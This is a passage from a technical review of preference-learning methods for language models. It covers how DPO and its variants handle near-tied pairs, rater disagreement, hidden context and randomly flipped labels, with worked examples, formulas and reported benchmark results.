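In one comparison, three versions went through the same DPO stage on the easier pairs. One then continued with DPO on the close pairs, one stopped, and one switched to supervised fine-tuning. The version that switched had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for answer length. Compared with ordinary DPO, the full method raised this rate from 9.4% to 14.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 5.1% to 7.7% for Mistral 7B.

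On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the Llama model scored lower with MixDPO (16.6%) than with DPO (20.4%), although Pang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across three benchmarks. MixDPO is also sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold to 1.0 lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5, which moves half of the dataset to supervised fine-tuning, lowered the win rate to 3.8%. Both rates are below ordinary DPO's, and the headline result uses the best of the three settings.

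MixDPO is sometimes a good way to use close pairs, but it doesn't confirm the information argument. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected response, so any gain comes from the text of the chosen response and not from the comparison. If the two responses are equally good, training on the rejected one should work about as well.

### A sweep of the rating margin

The most direct data on how wide a gap to require come from Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They studied Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which in practice is DPO repeated over several rounds with fresh data. In each round the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates them from 0 to 6, together with a response of its own. Two responses become a preference pair if their ratings differ by at least a set margin. The researchers trained Llama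 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds with minimum margins from 1 to 5 and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts:

| Minimum rating gap | Pairs selected | Mean rating of rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

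The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, while the win rate stayed within a range of 2.4 points. All five models beat the starting model's 31.7%. These results do not by themselves show that close pairs add nothing, or that they do no harm.

But the sweep can't establish either. Each setting is a minimum gap, so every run includes the pairs with the widest gaps, and no run uses only close pairs. The closest pairs, those with equal ratings, are missing from every run. As the minimum rises, the rejected responses get much worse, the number of training steps falls, and the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's response is chosen rises from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. Any of these changes could hide an effect of the gap itself. For instance, adding close pairs might do harm that the extra training steps make up for.

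Tsai and colleagues trained each model only once, so random variation between runs is another problem. A run with the same minimum gap of 2 in their other experiments, which used different scripts, scored 43.9%, compared with 37.7% here. That difference is more than twice the range of the whole sweep. GPT-4o was also the rater, the opponent and the judge. The researchers say that the sweep doesn't isolate a single factor, but it does show that fewer than 2,000 pairs with very wide gaps were enough to get most of the improvement available in this set-up.

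### Soft labels

Dropping a pair and treating its label as certain aren't the only options. The simplest alternative is to replace the label with an estimate $q$ of the share of raters who would agree with it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q \log \sigma(s) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-s)$$

This has the same form as the average loss over many raters, so its minimum is at $s = \text{logit}(q)$. When $q = 0.55$, the gradient pushes $s$ back down if it rises above 0.20.

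$q$ is hard to estimate. Estimating it from votes requires several labels per pair, and a gap between ratings has no fixed conversion into a probability. A single value of $q$ for the whole dataset doesn't suit every pair either. With $q = 0.9$, every pair has a target of 2.20, which is far too high for a near-tie and too low for a preference that 99% of raters share.

The theoretical form of DNO uses a soft-label loss, in which $q$ depends on how often each response would beat the current model's own responses. The practical form sets $q$ to 1 and keeps only pairs with a wide rating gap, where this approximation should do less harm. Filtering by gap therefore partly substitutes for soft labels. Tsai and colleagues trained only with the practical form, so they did not measure how much the substitution hurts performance.

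### Models with an explicit tie

If raters can declare a tie, the DPO loss can use the ties directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with two older extensions of it that assign a probability to ties.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They supposed that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$ and reports a tie instead. With $\nu = e^\alpha$, the probabilities are

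$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(s - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(s-\alpha)\,\sigma(-s-\alpha)$$

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 keeps a property of Bradley-Terry that Rao and Kupper's loses: the odds of A winning against B winning depend only on the two rewards. Its probabilities are

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s} + 2\nu e^{-s/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-s/2}\, P(\text{win})$$

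In both models, $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The researchers assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives $\nu = 3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson. With $\nu = 1$, Davidson's formulas simplify to $P(\text{win}) = \sigma(s/2)^2$ and $P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(s/2)\,\sigma(-s/2)$. These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each using half the reward difference, where a split vote counts as a tie.

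The new losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D, are the negative logarithm of the probability of the outcome the rater reported. For a tie, the gradient is zero at $s = 0$, where training starts, so tied pairs have no effect on the first update. After that, they pull $s$ towards zero. For a clear win, no finite $s$ minimises the loss, as in DPO.

DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same mixture of clear and tied pairs that had made DPO worse, performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and had a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. Their margins on unseen ties varied much less, with standard deviations of 1.3 for DPO-RK and 2.0 for DPO-D at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 13.2 for DPO trained on clear pairs. The researchers also used the Rao-Kupper formulas to classify unseen pairs as clear or tied. DPO-RK correctly classified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the ties, compared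 with 87.1% and 33.1% for DPO trained on clear pairs.

The tie models make tied pairs harmless and keep the policy closer to the reference, but they don't produce better translations or summaries than leaving the ties out. They also require tie labels, which ordinary preference datasets don't include. For translation, the researchers identified ties with the automatic metric. For summaries, they first trained a DPO model and then treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin under each prompt as a tie. PLC-DPO, a later method, detects ties during training instead. A small reference margin isn't enough to label a pair as a tie, because two responses can be equally probable without being equally good.

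### Target margins that shrink for close pairs

Another family of methods subtracts a target margin $\gamma_i$ from each pair's implicit margin $s_i$, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(s_i - \gamma_i)$ and the update weight becomes $\sigma(\gamma_i - s_i)$. A larger target gives a pair more weight. The methods differ in how they set a lower target for close pairs.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, introduced γ-PO, which sets the targets from the model's own margins during training. For each batch, it chooses the targets that minimise

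$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(s_i - \gamma_i)\big] + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}\,\Big\|\,\text{uniform}\right)$$

The first term pushes targets down, most strongly for pairs with a small $s_i$. The second term penalises unequal targets, and the constant $\tau$ (unrelated to MixDPO's threshold) sets the balance between the two terms. Pairs with small margins therefore get smaller targets than pairs with large margins.

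Sun and colleagues argue that this amounts to label smoothing, a form of soft label, with more smoothing for more ambiguous pairs. Their formula for the equivalent amount of smoothing assumes that the change in the target is much smaller than the margin, an assumption that fails for the closest pairs. The formula also gives a negative amount of smoothing when a pair has a positive margin and a lowered target, because they match the values of the two losses. Matching the gradients instead gives the direction they describe.

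The resemblance is limited in any case, because a target margin only moves the loss curve sideways. The loss still falls without limit as $s$ grows, and with a target of zero it is the ordinary DPO loss. The table compares the pull on $s$ for a near-tie under each loss, where a positive number means that the update raises $s$:

| Loss for a near-tie | Pull at $s = 0$ | Pull at $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
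| DPO | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| DPO with a target margin of 0.5 | +0.62 | +0.18 |
| Soft label, $q = 0.55$ | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Tie under Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 0 | −0.23 |
| Tie under Rao-Kupper, $\nu = 3$ | 0 | −0.67 |

Only soft labels and tie models reduce a margin that has grown too large. Target margins change the weight of a near-tie relative to other pairs, which can still help when training stops early.

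γ-PO may also misidentify which pairs are nearly equal in quality. When it is built on DPO, all implicit margins start at zero, so it can't yet tell pairs apart. Later, a small margin can mean that the responses are close in quality, but it can also mean that the model is slow to learn a clear preference.

The main results use a version built on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and compares per-token log-probabilities. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Sun and colleagues report that the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0%, but the raw win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. However, each training pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, as scored by a reward model. This selection removes most near-ties, so the gains are little evidence of how the method handles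 them.

SA-DPO sets its targets by how much the responses differ in meaning. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly. On the 20% of test pairs with the most similar responses, accuracy was 70% with SA-DPO, 65% with SimPO and 59% with DPO. Among pairs with more distinct responses, SA-DPO beat DPO by only 2.4 points. These results are better evidence for the method than the near-synonym test, although here too, responses with similar meanings can differ in quality.

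Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, collect the missing information about strength from the labeller. The labeller sees two preference pairs and judges which preference is stronger. The model's margin on the weaker pair then serves as the target for the stronger one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}(\hat{s}_{\text{weak}},\, 0,\, M)\big)$$

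The hat means that a slowly updated copy of the policy computes the weaker pair's margin, and the clipping keeps it between 0 and a chosen maximum $M$. The gradient doesn't pass through this term. If it did, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

A pair affects the gradient only when it is the stronger of the two pairs being compared, so its influence depends heavily on which pairs it is compared with. If developers compare pairs at random, a pair stronger than 10% of the others contributes in only about 10% of its comparisons, so the closer a pair is in quality, the less often it contributes. Chittepu and colleagues also tried a scheme in which every pair is the stronger one in the same number of comparisons.

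Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with both schemes. The equal scheme predicted the test labels about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best of the other methods, which included DPO with the true rating gaps as target margins. But its advantage came from close pairs, and it did worse on pairs with wide gaps. Random comparisons gave lower accuracy but margins that followed the true gaps more closely, and they recommend this scheme when the quality of the generated text matters more than classification. Accuracy counts a near-tie as much as an obvious choice, so a method can improve its score by learning distinctions that hardly matter to users.

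In these experiments, the comparisons came from the dataset's own ratings and had no errors relative to the test labels. A human labeller would find it hard to say which of two similar preferences is stronger, so the new label would be nearly random, just as the original label is when two responses are nearly equal in quality.

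## Preferences that change with context

A pair can look like a near-tie even when every rater has a firm opinion about it. Suppose that, of the raters who compare the six-minute and ten-minute egg responses, 60% like runny yolks and choose the six-minute one with probability 0.9, while the other 40% like firm yolks and choose it with probability 0.1. A label from a random rater then favours the six-minute response with probability

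$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

DPO fits this pooled rate, so the best implicit margin is $\text{logit}(0.58) = 0.32$. Fitted separately, the first group would have a margin of +2.20 and the second group −2.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy margin should move 22 nats towards the runny yolk for the first group and 22 nats away from it for the second. Instead, it moves 3 nats towards the runny yolk, which doesn't match either group's preferences.

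The average loss starts at 0.693 and can't fall below 0.680 however many labels are added, whereas a model given each rater's taste would reach 0.325. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues show more generally that when preferences come from a mixture of subgroups, a single Bradley-Terry reward model has an error that no amount of data removes.

A single label from the minority is easy to mistake for a sign-flipped one. In the example, 42% of labels favour the ten-minute response: 36 percentage points come from people who like firm yolks, and the other 6 come from people who chose against their own taste. A developer who reversed these labels to correct them would overwrite a real preference six times out of seven. If only 10% of raters liked firm yolks, only half of the labels favouring the ten-minute response would reflect real preferences.

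Judgements can also shift with something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the responses. Suppose the true reward difference is 1.39, so that 80% of raters should pick the better response, but raters add a bonus of 1 to the reward of whichever response appears first. They then pick the better response 92% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. If the order is random, the pooled rate is 76% and the best margin is 1.13, which still favours the better response, but by less than it should. If one model's responses always come first, the margin shifts by the full bonus in that model's favour.

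### What preference learning converges to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the model "hidden context". It includes the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, and passing influences such as the day of the week. They write the reward as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is a response and $z$ is the hidden context, and let $p(a,b)$ be the chance that $a$ beats $b$ when $z$ varies at random. They then prove that a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance of winning against the alternatives:

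$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a model that can give any response any score. It also assumes that presentation order doesn't matter, so the theory covers an order effect only after random ordering has averaged it out. DPO minimises the same loss with a different formula for the reward, so the result should also hold for DPO under the same ideal conditions.

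The Borda count, a method from voting theory, can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank a six-minute egg first, an eight-minute egg second and a ten-minute egg third, while 40% rank them eight, ten, six. The six-minute egg beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so its average is 60%. The eight-minute egg gets 40% against the six-minute egg and 100% against the ten-minute egg, so it wins with an average of 70%. Without the ten-minute egg in the data, the six-minute egg would have won. The outcome therefore depends on which other responses the dataset contains.

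Raters can exploit this. If the 60% falsely claimed to like the eight-minute egg least, its average would drop to 40% and their favourite would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known property of the Borda count.

An alternative is to rank responses by their average reward over all contexts. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. They can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and are mildly annoyed to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the poorer students.

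For example, if 80% of users choose the response that mentions the grant with probability 0.35 and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.99, the pooled probability is 0.478, which gives a margin of −0.09 against mentioning the grant. The average reward difference, however, is +0.42 in favour of mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average-reward ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which response a person preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them.

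### How often people disagree, and about what

The best evidence on human disagreement comes from datasets that keep every rater's vote. One of them, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, 227 people took part, and each pair has two votes from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. After pairs with very long texts were removed, 26% of the remaining votes were ties.

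*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref and the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response. It counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about the better response and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. A stricter definition requires raters on both sides to have a significant preference, as in the egg example, and it covers 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

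To find out why people disagreed, the researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
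| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters disagreed most often about how much detail a response should give. Some of these raters preferred the shorter response, which complicates the usual account of length bias as a preference for longer responses. Raters also often disagreed about when and how a model should refuse a request. Where the task was unclear, the two responses were usually based on different sensible readings of the prompt. For example, when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described such a server in the first person and the other displayed its command prompt.

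Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences instead of raters' mistakes. The table supports this only in part. Coders can see that two responses differ in length but not that a rater misclicked, so they would probably count a misclick on such a pair as a disagreement about detail. The last row also combines raters who weighed an error differently with raters who didn't notice it, and the second group did make a mistake. Because the samples are small, each percentage is uncertain by around ten points. Still, many of the disputes concern matters with no right answer for everyone, and a method that assumes random errors will wrongly treat them as mistakes.

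Labels from AI judges show even less of this disagreement. In the same study, a language model acting as judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed, 76% of those on which they sharply disagreed, and only 43% of those that most people had called a tie. A dataset labelled by this judge would therefore have definite labels on many pairs that split human raters, with no dissenting votes to show it.

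### Several criteria in one label

A single rater can also be torn when one response is better by one criterion and worse by another. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters labelled one half for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, but developers often train on both halves together without recording which criterion each label used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on held-out helpfulness comparisons. The model trained on the helpfulness half agreed with the human labels 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the model trained on both halves and 49.5%, no better than guessing, for the model trained on the harmlessness half.

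They also built reward models that predict a range of rewards for each response, with a mean and a variance. The share of the variation that the text itself explains is

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\text{mean reward}]}{\text{Var}[\text{mean reward}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{variance of the reward}]}$$

and the rest is a measure of hidden context. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The model had no information about which half a pair came from, so the drop is a real sign that the method detects a mixture of criteria. The absolute values mean less. With a different way of representing the range, the same three figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so a value of 0.53 can come from a mixed dataset or from a single-criterion one.

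*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the effect on DPO. It studies diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. A rater may choose a picture for its composition even though the other has better texture. DPO then raises the probability of everything in the chosen picture, including its worse texture.

For a given criterion, let $p_a$ be the share of pairs in which the chosen image is better on that criterion and $p_c$ the share in which it is worse. An update on the first kind of pair moves the model forward on the criterion by $m_a$ on average, and an update on the second kind moves it back by $m_c$. The variance of the progress per update is then at least

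$$p_a\, p_c\, (m_a + m_c)^2$$

The paper argues that this makes the model oscillate and converge badly. The inequality is correct, but variance alone doesn't prevent learning. If 70% of pairs agree with the criterion, 30% conflict with it, and $m_a = m_c = 1$, the variance is at least 0.84, but the average progress is still +0.4 per update. Some conflict is also unavoidable when people make trade-offs. A label that favours composition over texture is correct if composition mattered more to the user.

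*Learning from Noisy Preferences* proposes Semi-DPO, which starts by finding pairs without conflicts. Five reward models score both images, and a pair counts as clean only if all five agree with the human label. According to the paper's project page, 176,999 of 851,293 pairs (21%) passed this test. The other 79% don't necessarily involve conflicting criteria. Even with only one criterion, five independent scorers that each matched the human label 73% of the time would all match it on just 21% of pairs.

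The model first trains on the clean pairs. It then labels the remaining pairs separately for different stages of image generation and retrains on its most confident labels. The early stages determine an image's composition and the later ones its details, so one image can be preferred in the early stages and the other in the later ones.

The results are mixed. On GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 47.3 overall with Semi-DPO, compared with 43.0 with ordinary DPO. The gain for the larger SDXL model was only from 58.0 to 58.4. On another benchmark, SDXL did worse with Semi-DPO than with ordinary DPO on colour, shape and texture, but better on complex prompts. Some of the other reported gains are weak evidence because they are in scores from the same reward models that selected the clean pairs. The method also has no direct equivalent for language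 models, which write token by token rather than going from composition to detail.

### Judgements that change when the meaning doesn't

Rewording a pair of responses can reverse which one a reward model prefers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a reward model as unstable on a pair if at least one change to the responses reverses the model's preference without altering their substance or which one people prefer. It attributes this instability to reward models relying partly on features that predict preferences well in the training data but are not robust to small changes in wording.

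The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. A classifier using these features detected reversed pairs much better than one using the raw activations. Suppressing the suspect features, without retraining the reward model, reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy.

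These experiments show that reversals are possible, but they don't measure how often ordinary wording causes them. The definition requires only one harmful change, and the researchers designed their changes to produce reversals, in one case revising the text repeatedly until the preference flipped. The experiments also provide no evidence about human raters.

The effect on DPO depends on how the wording varies. If a reward model labels the pairs and the fragile features occur equally often in good and bad responses, its errors weaken the fitted preferences, as random ordering does. If one of the models that wrote the responses often uses a phrase that raises the reward model's score, the errors push DPO toward that model's style.

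A developer can check for this by asking the judge about several ordinary rewordings of a pair, in both orders, and can then use the share of verdicts favouring each response as a soft label. If six of eight verdicts favour A, the target margin is $\text{logit}(0.75) = 1.10$. This takes eight judgements instead of one and doesn't remove a steady bias such as length bias.

### Recording the context

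When a preference really depends on context, the obvious remedy is to write the context down. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the problem into two steps, working out the context and then judging the responses in that context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward difference in the correct context $c$, let a hat mark a model's estimate, and let $\hat{c}$ be the context the model assumes. The total error is then at most

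$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c\big| + \big|\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\big|$$

The first term is the error in judging the responses once the context is known, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. In the egg example, suppose a model estimates the reward difference as +2.0 for people who like runny yolks and −2.0 for people who like firm ones, and the true difference for someone who likes firm yolks is −2.2. The model's error is 0.2 if it is given the person's taste and 4.2 if it assumes the wrong one, with nearly all of the larger error coming from the second term. Pitis and colleagues suggest that for ambiguous prompts it may be better to pay raters to specify the context than to rank more responses.

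The remedy works only if models pay attention to the context. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the same two responses appear with two contexts that reverse the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context favours the essay with nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours the essay on the economics of the food industry. The table gives the agreement with the correct labels for a reward model based on Mistral 7B, and for a version that the researchers fine-tuned to use context:

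| Test set | No context | With context | With context, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed preferences | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| Reward Bench | 81.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| HHH | 89.1% | 90.5% | 91.9% |

The 51% in the first row follows from the design, because every preference is paired with its opposite and a model without the context can only guess. The 98.5% is inflated, because the researchers chose examples that are easy to judge once the context is known. The first two rows still show that the original model did not fully use the context and that fine-tuning helped. The gain on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, suggests that missing context matters for real votes too, unless the added descriptions sometimes revealed which answer had won. Pitis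 and colleagues note that a context could in principle name the preferred response. Judging would then be trivial, and the only difficulty would be guessing the context.

These results are for reward models. With DPO, a developer can add the context $z$ to the prompt and condition every log-probability on both. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) applies a similar approach to image models, making the reward depend on the criterion. Work on language models offers the alternative of training only on pairs without conflicts, but the paper argues that this wastes data.

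The details of the loss matter. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, also insert a context into the prompt for both the policy and the reference model. The context is the rating criterion for HH-RLHF, and the name of the forum for a dataset of Reddit posts. Their loss for one pair is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\sigma\big(s(x, u_k)\big)$$

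where $s(x,u_k)$ is the implicit margin with context $u_k$ in the prompt. The $K$ contexts come from the dataset as a whole, so a label that a rater gave for harmlessness also trains the model in the helpfulness context. If two raters chose opposite responses because they applied different criteria, this loss pulls the margin towards the same compromise in both contexts. Le and colleagues want a single preference that doesn't depend on context, and they report better results than with DPO. But a developer who wants the answer to change with the context should train each pair only in its own. The method also assumes that the dataset records every relevant context, which seems unlikely for tastes and backgrounds.

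### Several labels per pair, and models of annotators

When nobody recorded the context, repeated labels can reveal part of it, but labels from different people aren't enough on their own. In the egg example, two random raters agree 51% of the time, and they would agree equally often if every rater chose the same response with 58% probability. But when the same person judges two similar pairs, the answers match 82% of the time in the egg example and only 51% of the time if everyone has that weak preference. To distinguish a clash from a near-tie, a dataset needs several labels from each person, or ratings of how strong each preference is.

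Some methods use these patterns to model annotators. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues describes EM-DPO, which learns how common each type of preference is and which responses suit it. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and refitting a model for each group. Such a method cannot group people if each person supplies only one label.

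A simpler way to find sharp disagreements is to look for pairs with small reward gaps, since a sharp disagreement should in theory produce one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random pair with sharp disagreement ranks as more divisive than a random pair with agreement. Guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary reward models, ranking pairs by how small their gaps were gave values between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

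The arithmetic assumes that the model has fitted many labels for the same pair. A reward model scoring a new pair generalises from other pairs and may have learned to give higher scores to one side of a common dispute, such as complying with a request rather than refusing it. Developers also usually train on the majority's verdict, which treats a 58% share as 100%. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined scores scored pairs that people sharply disagreed about more like clear preferences than ties. The average gap between the two responses was 1.34 points for these pairs, compared with 1.57 when people agreed on a preference and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

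Reward models that predict a range did better. One version, trained on all the individual votes, predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and marks a pair as divisive when

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

is low, with the constant $\lambda$ tuned on separate data. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual votes as accurately as the ordinary models. A version that predicts the distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These values are better than chance but too low for deciding the fate of individual pairs. Developers could use them to choose which pairs deserve more labels.

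### When disagreement is treated as noise

Methods that treat every departure from the majority as noise can erase minority preferences more thoroughly than plain DPO does. When 58% of labels favor one response, DPO's best margin is 0.32, which still reflects the other 42%. If a developer replaces all the labels with the majority's choice, the best margin becomes infinite and the labels no longer reflect the minority's preference. In the admissions example, the cleaned data would teach the chatbot to leave out the Pell Grant altogether.

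Defenders of cleaning can reply that some disagreement comes from carelessness, and that a model that knows nothing about the user still has to give some answer. Weighting people by the strength of their preferences also carries a risk, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A model can sometimes avoid choosing by covering both cases or asking what the user meant, but current evaluation can discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers covering several readings of an unclear prompt, and 6.9 to clarifying questions.

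The point about carelessness is sound, but carelessness is hard to identify. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who sometimes see two responses and click the better one. In their model, a user prefers the first response with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of the whole population that prefers it and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The two responses come from a stronger and a weaker model, so attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often. The method estimates each user's attentiveness and keeps the labels of the attentive ones.

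Choices alone can't separate $\eta$ from $p$. A fully attentive user facing a 60% preference chooses the first response 60% of the time, and so does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 facing a unanimous preference. Cai and Li therefore have experts label a few dozen examples to estimate $p$. They also assume, in their main analysis, that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for all users. The method would therefore give a careful user who reliably prefers the weaker model's shorter answers an attentiveness near zero and discard their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users first when the assumption fails, which again takes several labels from each person.

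## Labels recorded the wrong way round

Reversed labels can produce the same statistics as differences in taste. In the egg example, differences in taste left 58% of labels in favour of the six-minute egg. Suppose instead that every rater prefers the six-minute egg with probability 0.9, and a faulty script then reverses 40% of the labels at random. The recorded labels again favour the six-minute egg 58% of the time. But here most of the labels against it are mistakes, so it makes sense to try to recover the original 90%.

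### The effect of one flip

Let $s$ be the implicit margin in favour of the response that is really better. A correct label has the loss $-\log\sigma(s)$, and a flipped label has the loss $-\log\sigma(-s)$. Since $\sigma(s)/\sigma(-s) = e^s$, the flipped loss is larger by exactly $s$. The gradients therefore differ by exactly the gradient of $s$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{flipped}} - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = \sigma(s)\nabla_\theta s + \sigma(-s)\nabla_\theta s = \nabla_\theta s$$

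The two weights always add up to 1, whatever the current margin. The margin only determines how the total divides between them:

| Implicit margin $s$ | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Correct labels needed to offset one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.88 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.98 | 55 |

At the start of training, one flipped label cancels one correct label on a similar pair. Once the model has learned the preference and $s$ has reached 2, offsetting one flipped label takes about seven correct ones.

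The table also shows how much a developer gains by correcting a flipped label instead of deleting the pair. Deleting the pair removes the downward pull, while correcting the label removes it and adds an upward pull. Deletion achieves half of what correction would at $s = 0$ and 88% at $s = 2$, where correcting the label therefore adds little.

### The effect of many random flips

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers response A to response B, and each label then has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of a flip. A recorded label favours A if the rater chose A and the label stayed intact, or if the rater chose B and the label flipped. The observed share is therefore

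$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = p + \varepsilon(1-2p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 20% of labels flipped, the observed share of labels favouring the better response is 0.74. DPO fits this share, as *ROPO* also proves, so the best $s$ falls from 2.20 to 1.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy margin moves 10.5 nats towards the better response instead of 22.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. Flips shrink the distance from an even split but don't change its direction while $\varepsilon$ is below one half. At exactly one half the labels contain no information, and above it DPO learns the opposite preference. The best implicit margins shrink unevenly:

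| True share preferring A | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Flipped labels reduce the margin most for clear preferences. With 20% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference has a best margin of only 1.39, so strong and overwhelming preferences end up with nearly the same margin.

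A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy margin move further for the same $s$, which compensates for some of the shrinkage. But one value of $\beta$ can't suit both close and clear pairs, because their margins shrink by different factors. Wu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, and DPO still did not match its results on unflipped data.

### Finite data and memorisation

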